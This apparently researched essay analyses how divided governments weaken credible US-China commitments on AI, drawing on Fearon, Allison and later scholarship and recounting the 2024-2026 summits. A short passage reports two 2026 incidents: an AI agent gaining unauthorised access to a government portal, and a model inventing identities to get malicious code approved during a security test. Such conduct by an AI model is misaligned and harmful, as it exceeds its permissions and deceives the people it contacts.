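# How factional governments weaken credible commitments in international AI agreements

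## What makes a promise between states credible, and what states have promised on AI

A credible commitment is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep, because when the time comes the promiser will still have an interest in keeping it or be bound to do so. The idea comes from game theory and the study of international relations. It matters especially between states because no court can force a great power to keep an agreement. When one government promises another that it will keep humans in charge of its weapons, or that it will send a warning if one of its AI models gets out of control, the second government (the counterpart) has to decide how far to rely on that promise.

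Presidents, ministries, legislators and advisers within a government disagree about AI, and whoever has the most influence this year may lose it by the next. A faction is a group of officials, agencies or politicians within one government that pursues its own line on a policy. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any international agreement on AI, both have such factions. The two governments have also reached a handful of understandings on AI since 2024, most of them a sentence or two long. How credible these understandings are depends partly on their wording and partly on who will be in a position to honour them.

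### When a state will keep its word

A commitment is a statement that leads others to expect a particular future action from the state that makes it. Its credibility is the degree to which the other party believes the action will follow. Credibility depends on the choice the state will face when it is later tempted to break its promise. Even a leader who sincerely makes a promise in September may find in March that breaking it has become attractive.

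Suppose that breaking the promise would then bring a gain of *G*. Suppose also that others would detect the breach and respond to it with probability *p*, and that their response would cost the promiser *C*. A promiser who weighs only gains and losses keeps the promise when

*p* × *C* > *G*

and the promise is credible when the counterpart believes that this will hold. If a secret training run in breach of an agreed limit were worth 10 units of advantage, and exposure would cost 30, the limit would hold only if the chance of exposure were above one in three. Doubling the penalty to 60 would bring the required chance down to one in six. So a heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection, up to a point. Loose wording does its damage through *p*. If nobody can tell whether an act counts as a breach, *p* is close to zero, and hardly any penalty is large enough to compensate.

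A promise can also be credible simply because *G* is tiny. States often promise what they were going to do anyway. Such promises are believable, but they are poor evidence of how the same states would behave under real temptation.

The cost *C* has several sources. The counterpart may retaliate or stop cooperating, and third countries may become warier of the promiser. A leader who breaks a public promise also faces an audience cost, which is the political damage suffered at home or abroad. These quantities are hard for an outsider to estimate because they depend on secret programmes, private intentions and domestic politics. The counterpart therefore looks for costly signals, which are acts that show intent because a state without that intent would find them too costly. Friendly words do not qualify, since a state that plans to cheat can say them as easily as one that does not.

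The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account of such signals in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He modelled a crisis in which one state tries to show another that it would fight over some issue, and distinguished two ways to do so. A leader can tie hands, by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later fails to follow through, or sink costs, by taking an immediate loss that can't be recovered whatever the leader does later. Fearon wrote about threats, but the distinction applies fairly well to promises of restraint.

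A president who pledges on television that no AI system will ever launch a major strike without a human decision is tying hands. The president gives up nothing when making the pledge. But if a leak later reveals that the armed forces have fielded a system that can launch such a strike on its own, opponents and allies can hold the president to the pledge, so it has raised *C*. A government that builds and staffs an expensive inspection centre for AI models, with no use outside the agreement, is sinking costs. The money is already spent when the government is later tempted to cheat, so it doesn't affect that choice. The spending is instead evidence that the government intended to comply, because one that planned to cheat would have had little reason to build the centre.

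In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war because a leader cannot easily back down. In equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. This result doesn't fit AI diplomacy so far, which consists mostly of statements that sink no costs and are too vague to tie anyone's hands, because an audience can't punish a broken promise it can't recognise.

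Fearon's model, like most of its kind, rests on the unitary-actor assumption that a state has one set of aims and chooses as a single person would. The same *G* and *C* then apply to whoever makes the promise, whoever carries it out and whoever is in office when breaking it becomes tempting. In a divided government these may be different people, and the promise can fail in three ways. The first is misread intent, where the counterpart hears one thing from the president and another from a ministry, and misjudges what the government wants. The second is non-delivery, where officials below the president don't carry out the promise. For example, a president may sincerely want to send Beijing a warning while the intelligence agency that knows about the incident prefers to keep it secret, and the agency's own gains and costs then determine the outcome. The third is reversal, where a faction with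 other aims takes control and the inequality that held for its predecessors no longer holds.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 analysis, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no obligations, so neither government had a commitment to break. The channel they opened did not outlast the change of administration in Washington.

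In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, and the understanding rests on the governments' accounts of the meeting. In July 2026 Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China.

The Lima wording does not settle whether a human's formal approval of a launch is enough. For example, an officer with a few minutes to decide might approve a launch because an AI early-warning system reports incoming missiles. The two presidents also did not provide any means for one side to inspect the other's command systems, which makes *p* very low. The promise is still fairly believable, because it is hard to see what either leader would gain by giving a machine the authority to launch. There is some possible gain, since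 a government that feared a first strike against its own leaders might want automatic retaliation, and Soviet planners considered such a system during the Cold War. But the gain is small, so the counterpart can learn little from Lima about how either government would treat a promise that required it to give up something it valued.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two presidents agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), which reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the promise in an answer at a press briefing on 19 May. In Xinhua's short account, Guo gave no date or agenda and did not name the agencies that would take part. The United States had issued no parallel statement by the time Asia Society published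 its analysis in July. In DigiChina's forum of specialists in US-China technology relations, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the editors wrote of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

A promise to hold talks is easier to verify than the Lima statement, because anyone can see whether the talks happen. China and the United States held theirs about four months later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, announced the dialogue on 24 September and said it took place during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. He Yadong called it their first dialogue on AI because he was counting from the start of the trade mechanism, which excludes the earlier talks in Geneva. The main American figure was Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. *U.S.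 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated in those meetings on creating a line for warnings about AI incidents.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments promised to establish a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither promise appeared in a joint text. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement as a single page, light on detail. The statement also included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis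 communications between the two militaries.

The two versions, both quoted in the news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" whose next exchange would occur "in November 2026". An exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

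The two texts also differ, more oddly, in what they call the technology. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) relayed the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use it. The official Chinese wording, which also appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses only "AI". Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a later official who wanted to read the American text narrowly could argue that an accident with an ordinary model is not an "SI incident". Nobody in either government has proposed that reading, and it would be a stretch, but a single agreed text would have ruled it out.

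The larger gap is the lack of a clear definition of an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what notice each side would owe the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 that show the difficulty. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. The published wording does not make clear whether either event would oblige American officials to alert Beijing.

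A government has most reason to stay silent just after one of its laboratories has suffered a serious failure, because a warning would expose a weakness and might reveal a secret programme. The counterpart cannot distinguish that silence from silence in an uneventful month. So *G* could be large and *p* small, the reverse of what credibility requires. The incident channel requires more than the Lima statement did and would be more useful if it worked, but as it stands the promise behind it is harder to believe.

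Some people on the Chinese side appear to have seen the problem. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss") is a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told its author that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The commentary proposed that they agree in that session on what counts as a major risk and how to grade severity, then on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Specifying those consequences would define *C*, which no published US-China understanding on AI has yet done. The commentary also called for more countries to be involved. These were one commentator's proposals, with no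 sign that American officials had accepted them, and Trump had said on 24 September that he wanted to leave the whole subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

### The Paris Call and the Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unlike the US-China understandings, the Call is a single text with named signatories. But "where appropriate" lets each signatory judge its own compliance,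 and the United States and China, the two governments whose restraint would matter most, did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The next day Bessent gave a speech in New York about the coming Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Testing before release was not in either September text. His expectation is weaker than a promise and gives China nothing to enforce.

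Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Their understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His descriptions of its scope varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that selects and attacks a single vehicle on its own would breach the first version but probably not the other two.

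If the agreement is as Bessent described it, it covers military operations in general, well beyond Lima's scope of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces have obvious reasons to let machines act faster than people can, in missile defence for example, so a state could gain substantially by breaking this promise. The promise is also less well documented than Lima, since the public has only one American official's recollection and no agreed wording to compare with later conduct. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a "major" operation, and whether a person who approves a list of targets in the morning is still "involved" when the machines strike in the afternoon.

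Trump told NBC about a second result of the meeting. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for the technology, but "we didn't get into the definition". A promise with no stated content cannot meet the credibility condition, because no action would count as breaking it.

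It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. As of 17 November, the talks had not yet been held, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the session as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the session had taken place. Officials may have talked privately, or the two governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, which the loose September wording would allow. If there was no meeting at all, the governments missed the only date they had both committed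 to.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne listed the meeting's business as final approval of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

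## The theory that policy comes from bargaining among officials, and its critics

Political scientists have argued since the late 1960s about how much of a government's foreign policy reflects its leader's choices and how much results from bargaining among the leader's subordinates. The answer affects whose word another government should rely on. What Trump told Xi in Shenzhen is good evidence of what the United States will do if the leader decides, but if the agencies decide, China would learn more by finding out which agency has to carry out the promise and what it would lose by doing so.

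The bureaucratic politics model is the theory that foreign policy results from bargaining among officials with different posts, interests and powers. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison presented its best-known version in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*.

### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy debated with a small group of advisers for about a week, then announced a naval blockade of the island. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. Allison explained the choice of a blockade in three ways, each based on a different assumption about what a government is.

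He began with the rational actor model, which treats a state as a single actor. The analyst asks what the United States wanted, lists its options and shows why a blockade served its aims best. Doing nothing would have looked weak, and an air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers. A blockade showed resolve and gave Khrushchev time to back down.

In the organisational process model, a government is a collection of large organisations that work by routine, and leaders can choose only from the options those routines provide. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike on only the missiles in Cuba. The Air Force, working from an existing plan for a massive attack on the island, proposed bombing airports and storage depots as well. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so the planners thought extensive bombing was necessary, and their commander would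 promise no more than 90 per cent success. Kennedy had already settled on the blockade when a closer look the following week showed that moving a missile took six days.

The bureaucratic politics model treats the decision to blockade Cuba as a bargain among people with different problems. Kennedy had said in September that Cuba held no offensive missiles and had promised to act if any appeared. With congressional elections weeks away, their discovery threatened him personally. His Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, argued at first that a missile fired from Cuba was no worse than one fired from the Soviet Union. Kennedy's brother Robert, the Attorney General, thought a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor. Nobody favored the blockade at first, but both those who feared a war and those who wanted to use force could accept it.

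Allison thought that analysts relied too heavily on the rational actor model and should supplement it with the other two. He compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and sees only the pieces move. The observer would at first assume a single player with a plan, but after several games might suspect that several people were arguing over the moves, or that somebody was moving the rooks by a fixed routine.

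### From an official's post to a government's act

To illustrate the steps of the bureaucratic politics model, suppose an American laboratory reports that one of its AI systems has copied itself onto servers abroad, and the government must decide whether to warn Beijing through the incident channel.

The players are the people whose posts entitle them to take part in the bargaining. Allison put the president, the main cabinet secretaries and the director of the CIA at the centre. He placed their staffs and the departmental officials who frame most of the problems and proposals around them, and legislators, journalists and interest groups further out. In the example, the players would include the Treasury Secretary, who has led the talks with China, several intelligence officials and probably the laboratory's own executives.

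A player's position depends largely on his or her post, hence the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit". The post determines what information an official sees and whose loyalty the official has to keep. Senior officials also want their organisation to stay healthy, which means keeping its influence, fulfilling its missions and securing the capabilities it needs, according to E-International Relations' summary of Allison's later work with Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official. Intelligence officials might therefore resist a warning that shows China what they can detect, while a diplomat who had spent months setting up the channel would want to use it.

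Allison thought officials' posts predicted their views most reliably on budgets and weapons purchases. He cited a dispute over the B-36 bomber, in which an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the Air Force Secretary praised it. He allowed that officials' views also reflect the "baggage" they bring to their posts, such as old convictions and debts to particular groups.

An action-channel is the regular procedure for handling a type of issue. It determines who takes part, at what stage and with what advantages, and which department carries out the decision. Different officials would handle, and could stop, a warning sent through the Treasury's contacts than one sent through a military crisis line.

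The players then bargain, and their influence depends on formal authority, expertise, control of information and a reputation for winning. They are also busy, and a deadline often forces them to decide before anyone has thought the matter through. Allison noticed that these conditions reward overconfidence. An official who is 51 per cent sure of a recommendation has to argue as if certain, because otherwise colleagues who sound surer will prevail.

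The government's final action may match no official's intention. In the example, the Treasury wants a prompt and full warning, but intelligence officials remove the technical details to protect their sources, and lawyers remove the laboratory's name. Each official can defend his or her own contribution, yet the message reaches Beijing three days late and contains almost no useful information. A Chinese analyst who assumes a single American decision-maker may well conclude that Washington is hiding something.

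### How one government reads another

Allison and Halperin took up that problem in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), which begins by asking why North Vietnam attacked South Vietnamese cities during the Tet holiday of 1968. An official in Washington would normally look for Hanoi's purpose. Allison and Halperin argued that officials tend to read a foreign government's acts as the deliberate choices of one mind, even though they know from experience that their own government doesn't work that way. An official who already favours a tougher policy will also find support for it in an ambiguous foreign move and use it against colleagues at home. So one state influences another mostly by strengthening some of the other's officials against their colleagues, and a signal of restraint can fail because it reaches the wrong people.

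Allison gave an example of the misreading in 1969. President Lyndon Johnson had called it a paradox that the Soviet Union was building a defence against ballistic missiles while its relations with the United States were improving. This is a paradox only if one actor chose both policies for one purpose. If different parts of the Soviet government were behind them, the missile defences were much weaker evidence that Moscow was insincere about détente. The same doubt would arise about a government that proposed AI safety talks and tightened its AI chip controls in the same month.

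Newer work suggests that the sender can cause as much trouble as the receiver. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, argue that the division of labour inside a government adds noise to its messages, so that what arrives abroad differs from what the leader meant. They used sources from six countries to study India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, and compared India's signalling before and after it reformed its institutions in the mid-1960s. Two negotiations by one country can't show how common the problem is, but they make it plausible that a leader's sincere message can be distorted without anyone sabotaging it.

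### Presidents, outlooks and offices

The most influential objection came early, in Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), which argued that officials bargain on terms the president sets. The president appoints the heads of the agencies, decides which of them to listen to and can dismiss those who resist. Robert Kennedy's post did not entitle him to take part in the Cuban missile crisis deliberations; he was there because his brother, President Kennedy, wanted him there. When the Soviets shot down an American plane, the president's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site, but he overruled them.

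Krasner thought the decision to rule out diplomacy and inaction at the start most needed explaining. Allison had listed the political pressures that made both options useless to Kennedy. Krasner replied that another president could have accepted the political damage, so the explanation has to lie in Kennedy's values. He added that agency routines can explain small adjustments but not sharp turns, such as President Richard Nixon's opening to China.

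Krasner also thought the theory was dangerous because it lets leaders blame the bureaucracy, leaving voters with nobody to punish. That worry also applies to promises between states. A leader who can plausibly blame a broken promise on the bureaucracy faces a lower audience cost, which makes the promise less credible from the start.

The best reply to Krasner comes from his own concessions. He accepted that agencies can set policy when the president isn't paying attention, and he found Allison much more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them. But Kennedy was giving the Cuban missile crisis nearly all his time when he ordered the Navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba and give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from ships' reported positions that the Navy had not promptly done so, though he admitted his reconstruction was partly speculative. The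 Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before Kennedy and his advisers knew it had made contact with Soviet vessels.

A president will rarely give an AI agreement that kind of attention. The president will focus on it for the days around a summit, and then other people will have to run it for years. So Krasner could be right about how a government makes a promise, while Allison is right about whether the government keeps it.

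Robert Art argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and American Foreign Policy* (1973) that Allison and his followers underrated the influence of domestic politics and of the outlook that senior officials of one generation share. Officials who all believed that the United States had to contain communism might disagree about how to do it, but that belief had already ruled out most of the alternatives. Their government posts explained only their disagreements over the options that remained.

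However, officials' outlooks are hard to separate from their posts, because agencies recruit people who like their work and then train them in it. In *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) list ideology, organisational affiliation and social surroundings as influences on how advisers interpret events and what they recommend. A shared outlook is also less likely to decide AI policy than it was to decide Cold War strategy. Officials who disagree about whether advanced AI is mainly a commercial product, a weapon or a hazard have no common doctrine, so their posts may influence them more.

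### Whether the model predicts anything

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of Allison's three models and concluded that, despite the enormous influence of his ideas, the models need substantial reformulation. They argued that the bureaucratic politics model includes so many variables, from personality to deadlines, that it excludes almost nothing, and that its conclusions do not follow from its assumptions. Such a model can draw attention to the right factors and still fail to predict what will happen.

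Disagreement among officials is not enough to produce an outcome that nobody chose, as the example of the AI warning shows. Suppose one official wants to warn Beijing within an hour, a second wants to wait a day, and a third wants to send nothing. If the president decides, the government does what the president prefers. If the three officials vote, waiting a day wins, since it would beat either alternative by two votes to one. If each has a veto, the government sends nothing. In each case, someone gets exactly what they wanted. An outcome that nobody chose requires a further assumption, for instance that one official controls the timing of the message and another controls its contents. Allison allows for such an arrangement but does not say when to expect it.

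Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* found that the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, which Allison revised with Philip Zelikow, left some of these conceptual problems unresolved. The strongest answer to them is that researchers can state particular claims from the model precisely enough to test. They have most often tested the claim that officials' policy positions depend on the offices they hold.

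David Welch concluded in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992) that officials' posts predicted their preferences poorly, even in the Cuban missile crisis, which Allison had used to illustrate the theory. McNamara ran the Defense Department but began as one of the advisers least inclined to use force. Krasner had noticed the same pattern during the Vietnam War in 1966 and 1967, when the Defense Secretary favoured diplomacy and the Secretary of State defended the military. A defender can answer that heads of departments are the people most exposed to the president's wishes, and that posts may influence their subordinates more. That is reasonable, but it gives up the part of the theory that would have been most useful to a foreign government, which sees far more of cabinet secretaries than of their staff.

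In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), Edward Rhodes tested the theory on the US Navy, a case where it should predict policy best. The Navy contains rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface-ship officers, each with an interest in buying more of what its own members operate, and the admiral in charge comes from one of them. If office and parochial interest drive policy, the mix of ships and aircraft should shift towards the aviators' preferences under an aviator and towards submarines under a submariner. Rhodes compared the Navy's forces and spending under successive chiefs and found that the chief's community did not predict them, and that competing ideas about what a naval war would be like were a better predictor.

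This result is more damaging than Welch's, because Allison had named budgets and purchases as the subjects on which an official's office best predicts their views. The model still has two defences. Congress and the Defense Secretary also shape what the Navy buys, so the admiral's own preference may have had too little effect to detect. Rivalry within one service also differs from rivalry between departments that answer to different secretaries, which an AI agreement would more often involve.

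### What advisers tell leaders in a crisis

The largest direct test of the maxim covers American crises from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) identified 61 occasions when a president and his advisers discussed using force, and collected 5,404 contributions by 176 speakers from meetings the president attended and memos sent to him. Schub labelled 475 passages by hand according to whether they dealt with an adversary's military strength or its politics, then trained a program to sort the rest. The program classified 88 per cent of passages correctly in tests. Schub also counted words such as "possibility" and "approximately" to measure how much uncertainty each agency expressed.

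Schub read the documents to compare how willing civilian officials in the State and Defense departments were to use force. Defense took the more aggressive position in 18 crises and State in 15, with no real difference in the other 28. If office determined what people advocate, Defense should have been more aggressive in nearly all of the 33 crises in which the two disagreed, but it was more aggressive in only 55 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 38 to 70 per cent, which is consistent with a modest tendency for Defense to be more aggressive but not a strong one.

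Individual officials also switched sides. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later Laird opposed using heavy bombers against industrial targets in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers went along with it.

Office did affect what advisers talked about. On a scale from 0 for wholly military content to 1 for wholly political content, the average for agencies other than the State Department was 0.51, and the State Department's was 0.13 higher. The gap persisted when Schub compared agencies within the same crisis, although a cruder either-or classification gave a less consistent result. State Department officials also sounded less certain, with words of doubt making up 5.6 per cent of what they said, against 5.0 per cent elsewhere. Schub attributes this partly to the subject, since a foreign leader's resolve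 is harder to observe than the number of tanks, and partly to expertise, since diplomats are better placed to recognise what they don't know about foreign politics. He also found some support for a third explanation, that the State Department attracts cautious people or makes them cautious.

So a president who leaves a department out of discussions may lose information that no other department would have supplied. The American side of the AI dialogue has run mainly through the Treasury Secretary. Schub didn't include the Treasury among the agencies he compared, so his findings can't show what it leaves out, but they are a reason to ask who else advises the president on China's intentions.

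Schub studied only advice that reached the president in crises, and he warns that the old maxim may hold better elsewhere. Outside a crisis, the president watches less closely, and a decision may more clearly benefit one agency. Most of the work on an AI agreement, including writing definitions and deciding which events to report, would be done under these conditions. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, also note that researchers have neglected some groups of officials. Nobody seems to have studied officials who handle AI the way Schub studied Cold War advisers.

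### How leaders arrange their own ignorance

Krasner held that leaders choose who advises them, but this doesn't explain why many choose badly. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, addresses that question in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). He notes that since the Second World War states have fallen short of their aims in more than half of the international crises they initiated. He argues that leaders are more likely to start such crises when the rules for consulting their diplomats, soldiers and spies keep useful information from them.

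Jost compares three main arrangements between a leader and the agencies. In an integrated arrangement, the agencies advise the leader together and can see and challenge one another's information. In a siloed arrangement, each agency reports to the leader but cannot check what the others report. In a fragmented arrangement, the leader decides largely without the agencies, so their officials have little reason to gather information.

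He coded these arrangements in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start crises in which they failed to reach their main goals. The arrangements were also surprisingly easy to change. Nearly two in five leaders switched from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. This fits poorly with the view that a permanent bureaucracy traps leaders.

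Jost argues that leaders accept worse information because well-informed officials can embarrass them in public, help their rivals or, in some countries, stage a coup. Mao Zedong consulted his officials while bargaining with the United States in 1962, and he avoided serious misjudgement. By 1969 he doubted their loyalty and had cut them off. He ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, believing that Moscow would respond by easing tensions, but Moscow escalated. Leaders of democracies also shut out officials. President Johnson distrusted the bureaucracy and cared most about his domestic programme, and he had narrowed his circle of advisers by the time the United States escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965. Officials had already run war games, which forecast that bombing would fail to end North Vietnam's support for the insurgency.

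Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, applies the same three types to China alone. One case in his book, the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan, is closely relevant to the incident channel. According to Mastro's review of the book, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025), Jost finds that Chinese agencies had no established way to scrutinise one another's accounts, and that this made China's leaders too confident about American intentions. An AI accident would put leaders in a similar position, because the first report would come from the organisation with the most reason to slant it.

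As Mastro objects, Jost writes as if officials usually had the right answer, when they too work from incomplete information and leaders can misread even a good report. A leader's insecurity could also explain both the poor institutions and the failed crises, since a leader who fears his own officials may cut them off and take more risks abroad. By 1969 China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, so much more than the flow of advice had changed since 1962. Jost also measured how well states choose their confrontations, which is different from how well they keep their promises.

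Still, his work suggests that Allison and Krasner may both be partly right. A leader may have the power to set up the advisory system and then be misled by it. Mastro thinks that Trump, with his domestic focus, appears to be creating fragmented institutions. If that is right, his control over American policy could grow along with his ignorance of what parts of his government are doing.

### Rival predictions for AI diplomacy

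A government may also exaggerate or stage its divisions, a possibility that neither Allison nor Krasner put at the centre of his account. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to make concessions, since the other side must then offer more or go without a deal. A president who says that the hard-liners in his cabinet will never accept a proposal may be describing a real constraint or seeking better terms. Robert Putnam later built this idea into his theory of two-level games, in which leaders bargain abroad and at home at the same time.

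The three accounts lead to different expectations about what an observer of US-China talks on AI should see.

| What to watch | If agencies drive policy | If the leader drives policy | If the division is a tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' positions | Each new holder of a post argues much as the last one did | Officials fall into line soon after the leader speaks | Officials clash in public and coordinate in private |
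| An agency acts against a promise | The leader's objection brings slow or partial change | The leader reverses the act on noticing it | The act stops when the counterpart makes a concession |
| Timing of disputes | They follow budgets and rule-making deadlines | They follow the leader's changes of mind | They flare up just before negotiations |
| Changes of personnel | Moving the task to another agency matters most | A new leader matters most | Little changes while the bargaining aim stays the same |

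A single episode will seldom show whether a policy came from bargaining among officials or from a leader's own choices. On 24 September 2026 Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI guardrails where it was, and late the next day the White House announced a standing dialogue and an incident channel. The Treasury may have kept negotiating independently. Trump may have changed his mind during Xi's visit, or he may never have considered a dialogue a guardrail. He may also have been playing down American interest in the agreement to avoid making concessions for it.

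The choice of negotiators is a little more informative. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva in 2024, but by 2026 the Treasury Secretary was the central figure. This change fits Krasner's account, because it shows a president choosing who takes part. Allison's account applies to what followed. The first AI dialogue of 2026 took place during trade consultations, where officials are used to exchanging concessions, and whoever takes over the channel may keep treating safety measures as concessions to trade. If that happened even when the president had asked for something else, it would support Allison's view that agencies shape policy.

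Real division usually harms a government in ways that staged division would not. Factions that are truly at odds leak damaging documents, miss dates their own side wanted to keep and sometimes wreck agreements that the leader needed. A government that is only pretending to be divided has every reason to stop before it does itself such harm. Looking for this harm could help show whether the disagreement between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip exports is real. This test is much harder to apply to China, because outsiders see few of the leaks and almost none of the internal papers that would reveal either the harm or a plan to stage the division.

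The best evidence may come from routine matters that leaders have no time for. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. If agencies are competing to control it, rival proposals should surface, or two offices may both claim the job. If the delay comes only from Trump's inattention, one instruction from him should end it within days. If Washington is withholding the appointment as a bargaining chip, it should name someone shortly after Beijing makes a concession.

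## Who holds power over AI policy in Washington and Beijing

Several offices in each capital could plausibly claim responsibility for the incident channel, and whichever gets it will need the others. Before a warning goes out, someone has to work out what the AI model did, judge whether telling a rival would endanger national security, weigh the damage to the companies involved, talk to the other government and give final approval. In July 2026, the Asia Society Center for China Analysis sorted the agencies of both governments by roughly these five functions and found no agency in either country that combined them.

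| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, in the Commerce Department; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of an expert network, CnAISDA |
| National-security review | National Security Agency (NSA), the national cyber director, the Director of National Intelligence | Cyberspace regulator, police and state-security ministries, the military |
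| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, White House science office | Planning commission, industry ministry, science ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, State Department | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Final political authority | President Trump | Xi Jinping |

### Washington's agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. Its staff evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI under voluntary agreements. They can make recommendations but cannot stop a release. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A separate Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), does have legal power. It runs export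 controls and is at the centre of the dispute over selling advanced chips to China.

The Energy Department has a smaller but unusual body of expertise. Since April 2024 its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. The NSA, the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and defends American networks, also knows a good deal about AI. Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the first rounds of talks with China. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, runs a White House office that coordinates cyber defence and has tried to take the lead on advanced models, though it has less influence than the Treasury or the NSA.

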